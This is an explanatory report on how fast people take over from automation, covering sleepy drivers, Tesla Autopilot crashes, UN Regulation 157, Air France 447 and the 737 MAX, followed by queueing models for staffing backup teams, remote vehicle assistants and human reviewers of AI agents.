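The evidence of harm is stronger for drivers who have been asleep. Wörle, Metz and Baumann tested 31 people in a simulator, both when alert and after waking from stable sleep, which they confirmed by recording the brain's electrical activity with electroencephalography (EEG). Fifteen seconds after waking, drivers made more errors taking over than when alert. They kept to their lane very poorly for the first three minutes and then recovered quickly, but their speed stayed unsteady for at least ten minutes, the whole period studied.

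*Resync* (2021) reports that an earlier study by Wörle's group found that sleep slowed reactions by about 3 seconds and that 60 seconds should be enough for a takeover. A minute may therefore be long enough to take control but not to recover normal driving.

Pilots on some long flights may nap for up to 40 minutes, a limit based on NASA research and meant to prevent deep sleep. In *Strategic naps in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) tested whether a similar limit would work in cars. Twenty-four people who had slept for about four hours the night before came to a simulator in the evening. They reclined and slept while the car drove for 20, 40 or 60 minutes. At the takeover request, the seat rose and a warning sounded, and drivers had 30 seconds to take control by pressing a button on the steering wheel. They then drove through a town.

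Drivers took longer to take over after longer naps, but they did not make more errors. Errors depended on sleep depth, as measured by EEG. Drivers woken from stable or deep sleep made more errors than drivers who had stayed awake, but only those woken from light sleep took significantly longer to take over.

The other analysis of this experiment may explain why. After waking from stable or deep sleep, drivers still had the slow brain waves typical of sleep, but their hearts beat faster. Tomzig and colleagues suspect that the stress of having to act while groggy raised their heart rates. An alarm and a countdown may therefore get sleeping drivers to press a button before they can think clearly. The drivers who stayed awake for comparison were also short of sleep, so the gap might have been wider if they had been rested.

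The evidence is mixed. In *Misuse or abuse of automation?*, Wörle and Metz had 30 people use a simulated Level 3 car and told them to stay alert enough to take over. Fourteen fell asleep at least once during two monotonous drives, one of which began at 6 a.m. after no more than four hours' sleep. When heavy rain triggered a takeover request on that early drive, 15 people were awake and 13 were asleep. Observers recorded takeover errors by 11 of those who had been awake and only 5 of those who had been asleep.

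This doesn't show that sleeping helped, because the drivers who stayed awake were also sleep-deprived, and people weren't randomly assigned to sleep or stay awake. Eleven of the 13 sleepers said they would sleep in such a car, and Wörle and Metz suggest that some people may cope better with sudden waking. One participant, a paramedic, was used to napping on call and responding quickly. Wörle and Metz also cite a study by Hirsch and colleagues in which short naps had no effect on takeovers or driving.

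Unlike the drivers above, who had to hurry, nine people in a Fraunhofer simulator could take over in their own time after a nap. They needed 1.5 minutes on average and about 3.5 at most over 33 drives, according to *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (2025). At 120 km/h, a car covers 3 kilometres in the average time and 7 in the longest. If drivers waited 15 to 20 minutes, as pilots should, the car would cover 30 to 40 kilometres. A car could start a handover that far ahead of a motorway exit, but not ahead of a sensor failure that comes without warning.

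### Which countermeasures work

Telling drivers to stay awake is unlikely to be enough. After one drive in Wörle and Metz's experiment, 17 of the 30 participants said they would sleep in such a car at least occasionally, and 11 of those 17 knew the rules forbade it.

Monitoring could catch drivers before they reach deep sleep, but it is hard to do reliably. Kreuzmair and colleagues compared two measures of eyelid closure with the investigator's sleepiness ratings and found correlations of 0.47 and 0.60, which means the measures accounted for only about 22% and 36% of the variation in the ratings. Today's cars can't reliably tell a driver who is resting their eyes from one who is deeply asleep, according to heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car*. Fraunhofer researchers estimate that a resting driver needs about ten seconds to be ready and a deeply asleep one at least two minutes,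 so mistaking the sleeping driver for the resting one could leave far too little time to take over. They are training an AI system to tell the two apart from posture and small movements, using EEG to check its answers. SWOV (2021), the Dutch road safety institute, judged new vehicle technologies against fatigue promising but their overall effect still unknown.

To limit tiredness, UDV recommended no more than 15 minutes of Level 3 driving at a time with nothing else to do. Half of the sleep-deprived drivers were moderately tired after about 20 minutes with automation, compared with about 40 minutes when driving manually. Half of the rested drivers with automation reached the same level after about 35 minutes, while rested manual drivers showed few signs of tiredness even after an hour. The 15-minute limit is based on ratings of tiredness, not on evidence that takeovers get worse at that point.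 Feldhütter and colleagues, also cited by Weinbeer, found no difference in takeover performance between 5 and 20 minutes of automated driving.

Giving drivers something to do may work better than shortening the drive. In a study by Schömig and colleagues, drowsiness stayed steady in drivers who did a quiz but increased in those who had no task. However, drivers holding a device take over more slowly, so UDV suggested a task that the car controls and could presumably stop when the driver had to take over.

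Naps help only if drivers have time to wake up properly. *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior* (Wörle, Metz and colleagues, 2021) found that sleepy and newly woken drivers both had trouble keeping a steady lane position and speed, but that lane keeping recovered quickly after a nap. Tomzig and colleagues concluded that the 40-minute limit on pilots' naps does not suit driving, because nap length was a poor predictor of how well people drove afterwards.

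A gentler or earlier alert might give people that time. The Fraunhofer researchers favour seat vibration combined with sound, because a shrill alarm alone can startle the sleeper or fail to wake them. *The Potential of Napping in Automated Driving* (2026) reviews other ways to shorten sleep inertia. Music has improved alertness and performance in some studies outside cars. Bright or red light makes people feel less sleepy, but its effect on performance is unclear. Putting a hand in ice-cold water has shown promise but is impractical in a car. The review found only one test in a simulated vehicle. A reaction game briefly raised drivers' arousal, but the researchers did not report whether it improved their driving.

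Drivers may not accept long waits either. In the survey of 280 people that accompanies the review, those who wanted to be awake before the automated drive ended asked for an average of 7.7 minutes' notice, about half the minimum that aviation guidelines recommend.

### From drivers to people at desks

Boredom, the body clock and sleep inertia affect office workers as well as drivers, but drivers' takeover times don't apply to office work, because a remote assistant or telephone nurse has to read or hear about a case before deciding anything. The closest equivalent in the driving experiments is the 12 to 15 seconds that tired drivers needed to check the mirror and speedometer, rather than the time they took to switch off the automation. If sleep loss harms accuracy more than speed, a tired nurse could give worse advice at 4 a.m. than at noon while answering calls just as promptly.

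How much boredom matters depends on the job. Flynn-Evans, a researcher on the supervision study, told NASA that people's ability to monitor a situation differs from their ability to engage in it actively. A nurse who takes calls all night is actively engaged, while an operator who waits for a rare alarm is more like the drivers in these experiments. Desk staff can usually stand up, talk to a colleague or drink coffee, all of which the experimenters prevented or discouraged. But a night shift lasts much longer than an hour in a simulator. UDV also warned that shift workers often build up a sleep deficit over several days, which could make them slower than people who had lost part of one night's sleep.

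Sending night requests to staff in a time zone where it is daytime should largely remove the body-clock problem, and the small effect of automation on Ahlström's daytime drivers supports this. But daytime staff could still become drowsy from boredom. Weinbeer's participants became extremely drowsy during ordinary working hours, although the music and the ban on caffeine encouraged this.

The closest match to a driver asleep at the wheel is a doctor asleep on call. The doctor can usually ask questions before deciding, while a driver with 15 seconds cannot, and experience of being woken may help. But the woken drivers kept to their lane worst in the first three minutes, and in many telephone consultations a doctor could reach a decision in that time. Where the case allows, waiting briefly between waking and deciding, or getting a second opinion from someone already awake, would address this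 risk more directly than answering the phone faster.

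## Takeovers outside the laboratory: test drivers, car owners and pilots

Drivers and pilots on real roads and in real cockpits could get hurt and usually didn't know a takeover was coming, so records of their takeovers avoid one weakness of simulator studies. But nobody assigned these people to conditions at random, and each kind of record exists because someone had to report a particular kind of event, often a crash.

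### Test drivers in California

California has required companies that test automated cars on its roads to report every year how often a car dropped out of automated mode, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). Engineers call this a disengagement. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi studied how long drivers took to respond, using records of tests from 2014 to 2017. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues report that the data covered 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with each manufacturer's mean response time between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72-second average from laboratory experiments.

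That overall average of 1.14 seconds mostly reflects the faster fleets. The four manufacturers' means range from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so the average would be at least about 1.4 seconds if each manufacturer counted equally. The overall average must therefore count each takeover equally, which means the slowest manufacturer supplied no more than about 14% of the takeovers.

Test drivers also had good reason to be fast. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) explain in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* that the rules required test drivers to monitor the car at all times and be capable of taking over immediately. A test driver isn't holding a phone, and someone who does the job for weeks gets far more practice than an owner. In the laboratory, free hands and practice each cut response times by roughly a second. Together they could account for most of the gap, so the California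 figures don't show that people respond faster on real roads than in simulators. The figures are also a poor guide to how fast an owner who has been reading would respond, because they come from trained people who were watching the road.

According to DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, drivers initiated more than 80% of the disengagements that companies reported from 2014 to 2019, because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or they didn't trust the car enough to wait. These cases have no takeover time in the usual sense, since the car made no request. An owner looking at a screen can't anticipate trouble in this way.

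The reports are also incomplete. *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) identifies several shortcomings in the reporting regulations. Successful takeovers that a company didn't class as disengagements were left out, and companies have not all counted in the same way, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the reports. Response times alone also don't show whether the car stayed in its lane.

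Drivers may not know when they have taken over badly. In the 2019 study by Favaro and colleagues, 40 people in a simulator had to take over and stay in their lane on an S-shaped curve. They left the lane in 69% of cases, and the average maximum drift was 3 feet at 55 mph and 6.5 feet at 65 mph. Yet all but one described the takeover as successful. Most (78%) responded first by accelerating and steering, and about a third of those later remembered having braked. These were ordinary drivers, not professionals, but the result is a reason to distrust any record of takeovers that relies on drivers' own accounts.

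### Owners who were supposed to be watching

The owner of a Level 2 car has much the same duty as a test driver, without the training or an employer to enforce it. The best-documented failures come from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot. The investigation began with crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, while the emergency vehicles should have been visible for about eight seconds, according to Fortune (2022). Any driver who waited for the car to hand back control had almost no chance of avoiding the crash. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that in 11 of the crashes, drivers took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds even though their hands were on the wheel.

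NHTSA's closing analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), covers 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Investigators excluded 377, for instance because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little evidence. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 14 people died. Investigators had enough data on 109 of these 211 crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

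| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78% either did not steer or steered less than a second before it.

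Simulator drivers with a time budget of 5 seconds take over in about 2 seconds on average, and more than half of these Tesla drivers had at least 5 seconds. But simulator drivers usually hear a request, whereas the driver of a Level 2 car may have to notice the hazard unaided. Slow braking can't explain a crash into something that was visible for ten seconds. NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged, although they had passed the car's attention checks, and that Autopilot's warnings did not keep them engaged. Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 to address the problem.

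Another 55 crashes followed handbacks that the drivers may not have noticed. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough switched off Autopilot's steering, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. In 43 of these cases, the crash came less than 5 seconds later.

The file contains only crashes and leaves out every owner who looked up and braked in time, so the table can't show how likely an owner is to miss a hazard that is visible for ten seconds. Some crashes are missing too, because Tesla's remote data mostly captures those that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve airbags. The crashes in the file do show that having enough time to react doesn't protect owners who aren't looking.

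In *Transition to manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on a public motorway with 26 people in a simulator. The motorway drivers generally resumed control faster when prompted, but results from the two settings correlated strongly, which supports using simulators to compare conditions. However, the motorway drivers knew that they were in a study and that a prompt would come.

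In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) instead studied 290 occasions when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off on everyday journeys. Drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on. Their most frequent glances away were downwards or at the centre console, for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. None of the occasions was an emergency, so the study doesn't show how the same drivers would have coped with one. It suggests, though, that the inattention in the crash files is an extreme form of common behaviour.

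### Ten seconds for a driver who may look away

At Level 3 the car has to ask. UN Regulation No. 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), applies to cars that drive themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists where a barrier separates opposing traffic. It calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and prescribes what happens next:

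- The request starts with a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration, and any entertainment on the car's own screens stops.
- The car keeps driving while it waits. Within 4 seconds it must escalate the warning, which must by then include vibration or another signal that the driver can feel.
- If the driver still hasn't responded, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began. It switches on the hazard lights and normally aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².
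- After a severe failure, the car may start the stop immediately.

The driver can still take over during the stop. If the driver only takes hold of the wheel, the car may hand over control once it has confirmed that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road ahead. This check is sensible given the experiments in which drivers put their hands back on the wheel before they understood the situation, although a driver who is holding the wheel can also end the automation by braking.

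The car may begin an ordinary stop no earlier than ten seconds after requesting a takeover, but the hazard may be less than ten seconds away. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before reaching it even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the request has to come at least 524 metres ahead. For an unplanned event, the car issues the request when it detects the problem, by which time the problem may be much closer. Until the driver takes over, the car has to avoid foreseeable collisions itself, including by stopping behind a stationary vehicle. The regulation thus follows Bainbridge's advice to leave failures that unfold within seconds to an automatic response.

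The log-normal estimate is that 1.2% of the older drivers who had been reading would take more than 10 seconds to respond. Fewer than 0.01% would take more than 19 seconds, by which time a car travelling at 130 km/h could have stopped, but a small experiment is very weak evidence about responses that rare. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried simulator trial took 25.7 seconds, longer than both limits.

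Ten seconds may not be enough if the driver also needs to understand the road. In one of the German insurers' experiments, 12 to 15 seconds passed before 90% of drivers who had been absorbed in another task had glanced at both the mirror and the speedometer. Some drivers would therefore take control within the limit without having made those checks. The automatic stop, which protects against a driver who does nothing, does not help if a driver takes the wheel after two seconds and misjudges the next lane, because the automation is off by then. Emergency braking must still be available.

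The regulation relies on the car to detect sleeping drivers. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, have each confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. The earliest ordinary stop comes 10 seconds later, so up to 55 seconds could pass between the driver's last sign of alertness and that stop, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. These checks should catch most drivers before they reach deep sleep, if the sensors can tell closed eyes from resting ones. The car requests a takeover immediately if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt.

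These timings come from the version that UN members adopted in June 2022, which raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists the later amendments up to June 2025. They cover topics such as lane changes, electromagnetic interference and restarting the engine, and none of the summaries mentions a change to the 10 seconds.

### Fewer cars that ask

By late 2026 European owners had little chance to test the rule in a new car. Mercedes-Benz shelved Drive Pilot, which worked on motorways at up to 95 km/h, when it updated the S-Class, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). BMW then dropped its Personal Pilot L3 from the updated 7 Series. Heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that the option cost 6,000 euros and worked only up to 60 km/h, and that BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. Stellantis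 had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

None of these companies has publicly given up on the idea for safety reasons. BMW is continuing development, according to Padeanu (2026) in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, and Mercedes told WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). But few people bought the existing systems, and BMW's worked only in slow traffic, so they can't have produced much experience of owners taking over at motorway speed.

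Mercedes is offering a more capable Level 2 system instead. UNECE states that the driver remains responsible under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers this kind of driver assistance. Owners would therefore move from a car that had to issue a takeover request, and normally wait at least ten seconds for a response, to one that may depend on them to notice the problem.

China, by contrast, granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025 and was working on a second batch by October 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). The first batch covered two models. In December 2026, TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported that the carmaker BYD had begun testing several vehicles on the road. A mandatory national standard takes effect on 1 July 2027,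 according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). It will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether drivers are ready and able to take over, according to China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Air France 447

Airline pilots have far more training than car owners, and they usually have more time to take over when the aircraft is cruising. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people aboard when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its final report (2012).

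| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 second | The co-pilot who is flying announces having the controls |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot remarks that they have lost the speeds |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning begins and sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns from a rest break |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the ocean |

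A takeover time of one second would be among the fastest in any driving experiment. But the co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. To recover, the crew had to lower the nose, but they never did so for long enough. The stall warning then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured airspeed had fallen too low for the computers to accept as valid.

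The original fault was fairly minor. The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, and holding pitch and engine thrust steady would have kept the aircraft flying. The BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings, and that they never recognised the stall. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. The autopilot almost always did the flying there, so the pilots had lost practice, which is the problem Bainbridge had described.

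A longer time budget would probably not have saved this flight, because the crew's understanding got worse as the minutes passed. But one accident can't show how often pilots fail in this way. The BEA also looked at earlier losses of airspeed readings on similar Airbus aircraft in cruise, and those crews had kept control.

### The response that Boeing assumed

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to take over from automation that didn't hand back control. A program called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. To stop MCAS, the pilots had to recognise that something was moving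 the tail without their command and switch off the electric motor that moved it.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would notice the nose-down movement, pull back on the controls, correct the trim promptly and, if necessary, follow an existing emergency procedure. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by triggering the movement without simulating the sensor failure that might cause it. Unlike the test pilots, the accident crews also had to deal with a control column that shook to warn of a stall and with alerts about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. They did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The board recommended that regulators require manufacturers to consider how all the alerts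 from a failure would affect pilots' responses.

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee's investigation (2020). The committee found that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and that Boeing's records described the result as catastrophic.

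The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, eventually switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The design was still unsafe because it relied on every crew working out that solution in time while several other alarms were going off.

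## How many people a backup team needs: the mathematics of queues

When a team backs up many machines or callers, a request may arrive while everyone is busy. Queueing theory, which grew out of planning telephone exchanges, estimates how long that request will wait.

### Why waits rise steeply near full use

The estimate starts from the offered load, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the average handling time. If 12.8 calls arrive an hour and each takes 15 minutes, the offered load is 3.2, and four people sharing the work are each busy 80% of the time.

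A team smaller than its offered load falls further behind every hour. A team only slightly larger also does badly, because requests arrive irregularly and staff can't save idle time from a quiet spell for a busy one. The team can clear a backlog only in its spare time. Staff who are busy 90% of the time have half as much spare time as staff who are busy 80% of the time, so they take about twice as long to clear the same backlog, and more requests join the queue in the meantime.

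*Queue & AI* (2026), a model of people reviewing work that an AI system has drafted, treats the reviewing team as a single server and breaks the mean wait into three factors:

Mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v²)/2 × handling time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and v is the standard deviation of handling times divided by their mean. The first factor is 1 when the reviewer is busy half the time, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The second is 1 if handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short tasks and a few long ones, and one half if every task takes the same time. If call lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 minutes, and one person answering them is busy half the time, callers wait 15 minutes on average. At 80% the mean wait is an hour, and at 95% it is four and three-quarter hours.

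### The chance of waiting and the mean wait

For larger teams, planners use the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang. It gives the chance C that a new request finds all m members of staff busy when the offered load is a:

X = (a^m / m!) × m/(m − a)

C = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m−1)/(m−1)! + X)

The terms before X in the denominator are the relative likelihoods that nobody is busy, that one person is, and so on up to m − 1 people. X is the relative likelihood that everyone is. The mean wait over all requests, including those that someone answers at once, is then:

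Mean wait = C × handling time / (m − a)

Leaving out C gives the mean wait for only the requests that have to wait. The formulas assume that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times are exponentially distributed, that staff take requests in the order they arrive, and that nobody gives up waiting.

In an invented example, one overnight crisis line has 40 counsellors and an offered load of 32, and another has four counsellors and an offered load of 3.2. Calls last 15 minutes on average at both, and counsellors at both are busy 80% of the time. For the small line, X is 21.8 and the other terms add up to 14.8, so C is 21.8/36.6, or about 60%. The mean wait there is 0.60 × 15/(4 − 3.2), or about 11 minutes, compared with about 14 seconds at the large line.

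| Counsellors | Offered load | Time busy | Callers who wait | Mean wait, all callers | Mean wait, those who wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 80% | 12% | 14 s | 1.9 min |
| 4 | 3.2 | 80% | 60% | 11 min | 19 min |
| 5 | 3.2 | 64% | 29% | 2.4 min | 8.3 min |
| 6 | 3.2 | 53% | 13% | 41 s | 5.4 min |
| 7 | 3.2 | 46% | 5% | 12 s | 3.9 min |

The small service needs seven counsellors to bring the mean wait down to about 12 seconds, and they are busy only 46% of the time. That is 75% more staff per call than the large service needs. A manager who cut the team to four because counsellors were idle for more than half the night would make the mean wait more than 50 times as long.

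Some callers wait much longer than the mean. With four counsellors, one caller in 20 waits more than 46 minutes. With seven, the small team's mean wait is close to the large service's, but one caller in 100 still waits more than 6.4 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes at the large service.

### The square-root staffing rule

When requests are independent, the number in progress at any moment varies with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the offered load. A load of 100 typically swings by about 10 either way. A load of 10,000 swings by about 100, which is only 1%. A larger team therefore needs a smaller margin in proportion to its size. *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) gives the resulting rule, in which β is a constant that depends on the level of service wanted:

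Staff = a + β√a

*Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017) traces the idea to Erlang and credits Halfin and Whitt with formalising it in 1981. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) describes their theorem that, as a team grows, the chance of waiting settles at a constant between 0 and 1 only if staffing follows this pattern. If the margin grows more slowly, nearly everyone waits, and if it grows faster, almost nobody does.

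The 40-counsellor service has a β of 1.41, since 32 + 1.41 × √32 is 40. With a load of 3.2, the same β gives 5.7, which rounds up to six people. The table shows that 13% of callers then wait, almost the same as the 12% at the large service. But the mean wait at the small service is three times as long, because the rule keeps the chance of waiting steady but not the length of the wait. Under square-root staffing, waits are inversely proportional to the square root of the arrival rate, according to *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014). A service with a tenth of the calls should therefore have waits about 3.2 times as long.

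The rule also assumes that managers know the arrival rate. Suppose calls run 19% above forecast at both services. The load on the 40 counsellors rises from 32 to 38, they are busy 95% of the time, and their callers' mean wait goes from 14 seconds to about 5 minutes. At the service with seven counsellors, the mean wait rises only from 12 seconds to about 31. The large team copes worse when the forecast is wrong because its efficiency comes from having little slack.

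### Callers who hang up

Erlang C leaves out abandonment, which the Erlang-A model adds by assuming that each waiting caller gives up at a constant rate. *New Perspectives on the Erlang-A Queue* (2017) notes that if waiting callers give up at the same rate as counsellors finish calls, the total number of callers waiting or talking is the same as if there were unlimited staff, which simplifies the calculations.

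With the same four counsellors, if callers are willing to wait 15 minutes on average, the mean time in the queue falls from 11 minutes to under 2, but about 12% of callers hang up without speaking to anyone. With three counsellors, fewer than the offered load of 3.2, Erlang C predicts a queue that grows without limit. If callers can hang up, the queue stays finite and the mean time in it is 3.7 minutes, but a quarter of callers give up.

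This is why a planner who allows for abandonment can use a negative β and employ fewer people than the offered load, as *Many-Server Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queueing Systems* (2020) explains. That may be sensible for a shop's order line, but on a line that people call in danger, waits are short partly because some callers give up before anyone helps them. The same paper covers the case where the most patient callers also need the longest calls. Congestion is then worse than the ordinary model predicts, because the callers who stay take up more of the counsellors' time.

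A stranded vehicle stays in a remote assistance team's queue until someone helps it or fetches it, so the queue doesn't shrink through abandonment, as a call center's does when callers hang up.

### Requests with a common cause

The next example, also illustrative, uses a fleet of 3,000 driverless vehicles with 70 remote assistants on duty. Those numbers roughly match Waymo's, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, but the request rates are invented because none of the companies that answered the senator disclosed how often assistants step in.

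On an ordinary day, each vehicle sends a help request every 30 minutes, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. That makes about 100 requests a minute and an offered load of 50. With 70 assistants, fewer than one request in 100 has to wait, and the mean wait is practically zero.

Then a storm hits, and half the fleet starts asking for help after every 5 minutes of driving. A vehicle that is already waiting sends no new request, so the queue can't grow for ever. If W is the mean wait in minutes, an affected vehicle drives for 5 minutes, waits for W and gets help for half a minute, which makes one request every 5.5 + W minutes. An unaffected vehicle makes one every 30.5 + W minutes. The assistants can finish 140 requests a minute between them, so the queue settles when:

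140 = 1500/(5.5 + W) + 1500/(30.5 + W)

The wait W comes to about 9 minutes, and at any moment nearly 1,300 of the 3,000 vehicles are stopped in the queue. Affected vehicles spend only about a third of their time driving. If assistants take requests in the order they arrive, vehicles far from the storm also wait about 9 minutes.

Average figures would barely show this. If such storms filled one hour in a hundred, they would raise the long-run offered load by only about one person, and Erlang C would still predict almost no waiting. The formula fails because it assumes that requests are independent. *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fallen tree, where the first vehicle to reach it requests help and so do the vehicles close behind.

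A shared cause also removes much of the advantage of size. Fluctuations in independent requests partly cancel out, so the margin only has to grow with the square root of the load. If a storm or a faulty software update raises every vehicle's request rate by 20%, it adds 20 people's worth of work for a team of 100 and 2,000 people's worth for a team of 10,000.

### Staffing models for driverless vehicles

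Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, applied these formulas to a much larger fleet, estimating how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself. On a Friday, about 25.3 million vehicles are on the road in the busiest hour of the day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift. Goodall required that a vehicle need help when no operator is free at most once in about 4.3 million hours, the rate at which airline pilots become incapacitated. If each vehicle needed help once every 397 hours and each request took 5 minutes, the country would need 19,072 operators, including those off shift. If each vehicle needed help every hour, the country would need 7.2 million.

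Tightening the target from one failure in 100 hours to one in a billion added only 6.3% to the number of operators, because the margin depends on a square root and is a tiny part of such a large team. The request rate matters much more, but nobody outside the companies knows it. Goodall used the rates at which California's test cars disengaged. Test drivers initiated some of those disengagements, and Goodall notes that future vehicles may ask for help more often than the reports suggest, because the test cars probably missed some situations that needed a person.

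Goodall also tested an unexpected surge of a million extra vehicles, modelled on an evacuation after a terrorist attack. In the busiest hour of the night shift, 57% of requests would have to wait, and the average wait would be 8 seconds. That average covers all requests, although Goodall describes it as the average for vehicles in the queue. Requests that had to wait would wait about 14 seconds. The waits are this short only because the surge is mild. It adds under 6% to the number of vehicles, and each vehicle still sends requests at its usual rate. The published figures fit requests that take 5 minutes. If requests took 10 minutes, handling them would require about 7,850 people at once, but the night team would have about 7,760, so the queue would keep growing until the surge ended.

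Hampshire and colleagues allowed for clustered requests by increasing the variance of demand. They assumed that a tenth of vehicles were driverless and that each request took 10 minutes. For the peak hour in New York, they estimated 103 remote drivers if requests were independent, 111 if the variance was twice the mean and 122 if it was four times the mean. For Phoenix, which has about a third of New York's traffic, the estimates were 43, 47 and 54. At the highest variance, clustering adds 18% to New York's team and 26% to Phoenix's smaller one. These increases cover ordinary clumping, such as several cars meeting one fallen tree, but would not cover the storm in the earlier example, which more than triples the offered load.

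Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied a system that deliberately turns each request for help into a cluster of tasks that arrive at the same instant. When a vehicle predicts trouble, software simulates many ways the next few seconds might go and sends each one to a different operator, so that the vehicle has a response ready for whichever one happens.

Teams need a much larger margin when tasks arrive in batches. The variance of the number of tasks in progress equals its mean when tasks arrive singly, but is (n + 1)/2 times the mean when they arrive in batches of n. With an offered load of 100 and a margin of two standard deviations, a team needs 120 people for single arrivals. Batches of nine raise the standard deviation from 10 to 22.4, so the team needs 145. Daw and colleagues concluded that planners who treat batches as only a higher arrival rate will always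 employ too few people.

They also found that staffing grows more slowly than the number of requests but exactly in proportion to batch size. Los Angeles has 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis but would need only 1.8 times as many operators. Doubling the batch size would double the staff in both cities. Operators in New York would be busy 87% of the time, compared with 73% in Phoenix. Even with batches of around 500 tasks, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis would need at most one remote operator per vehicle.

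Remote driving takes more staff than remote advice because the operator is occupied for as long as the vehicle needs driving. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled trucks with three remote operators for every ten vehicles, and a queue still formed and caused delays. The surge example has about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, which works only because each request takes 30 seconds.

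Similar models now cover AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and refer some decisions to people. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing such agents, applies Erlang C to these referrals and compares the mean wait with how long the action can still be undone. If the mean wait is longer, human oversight comes too late. The rule for when an agent must ask a person also sets the arrival rate, so designers have to choose the rule and the number of staff together.

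### How many machines one person can supervise

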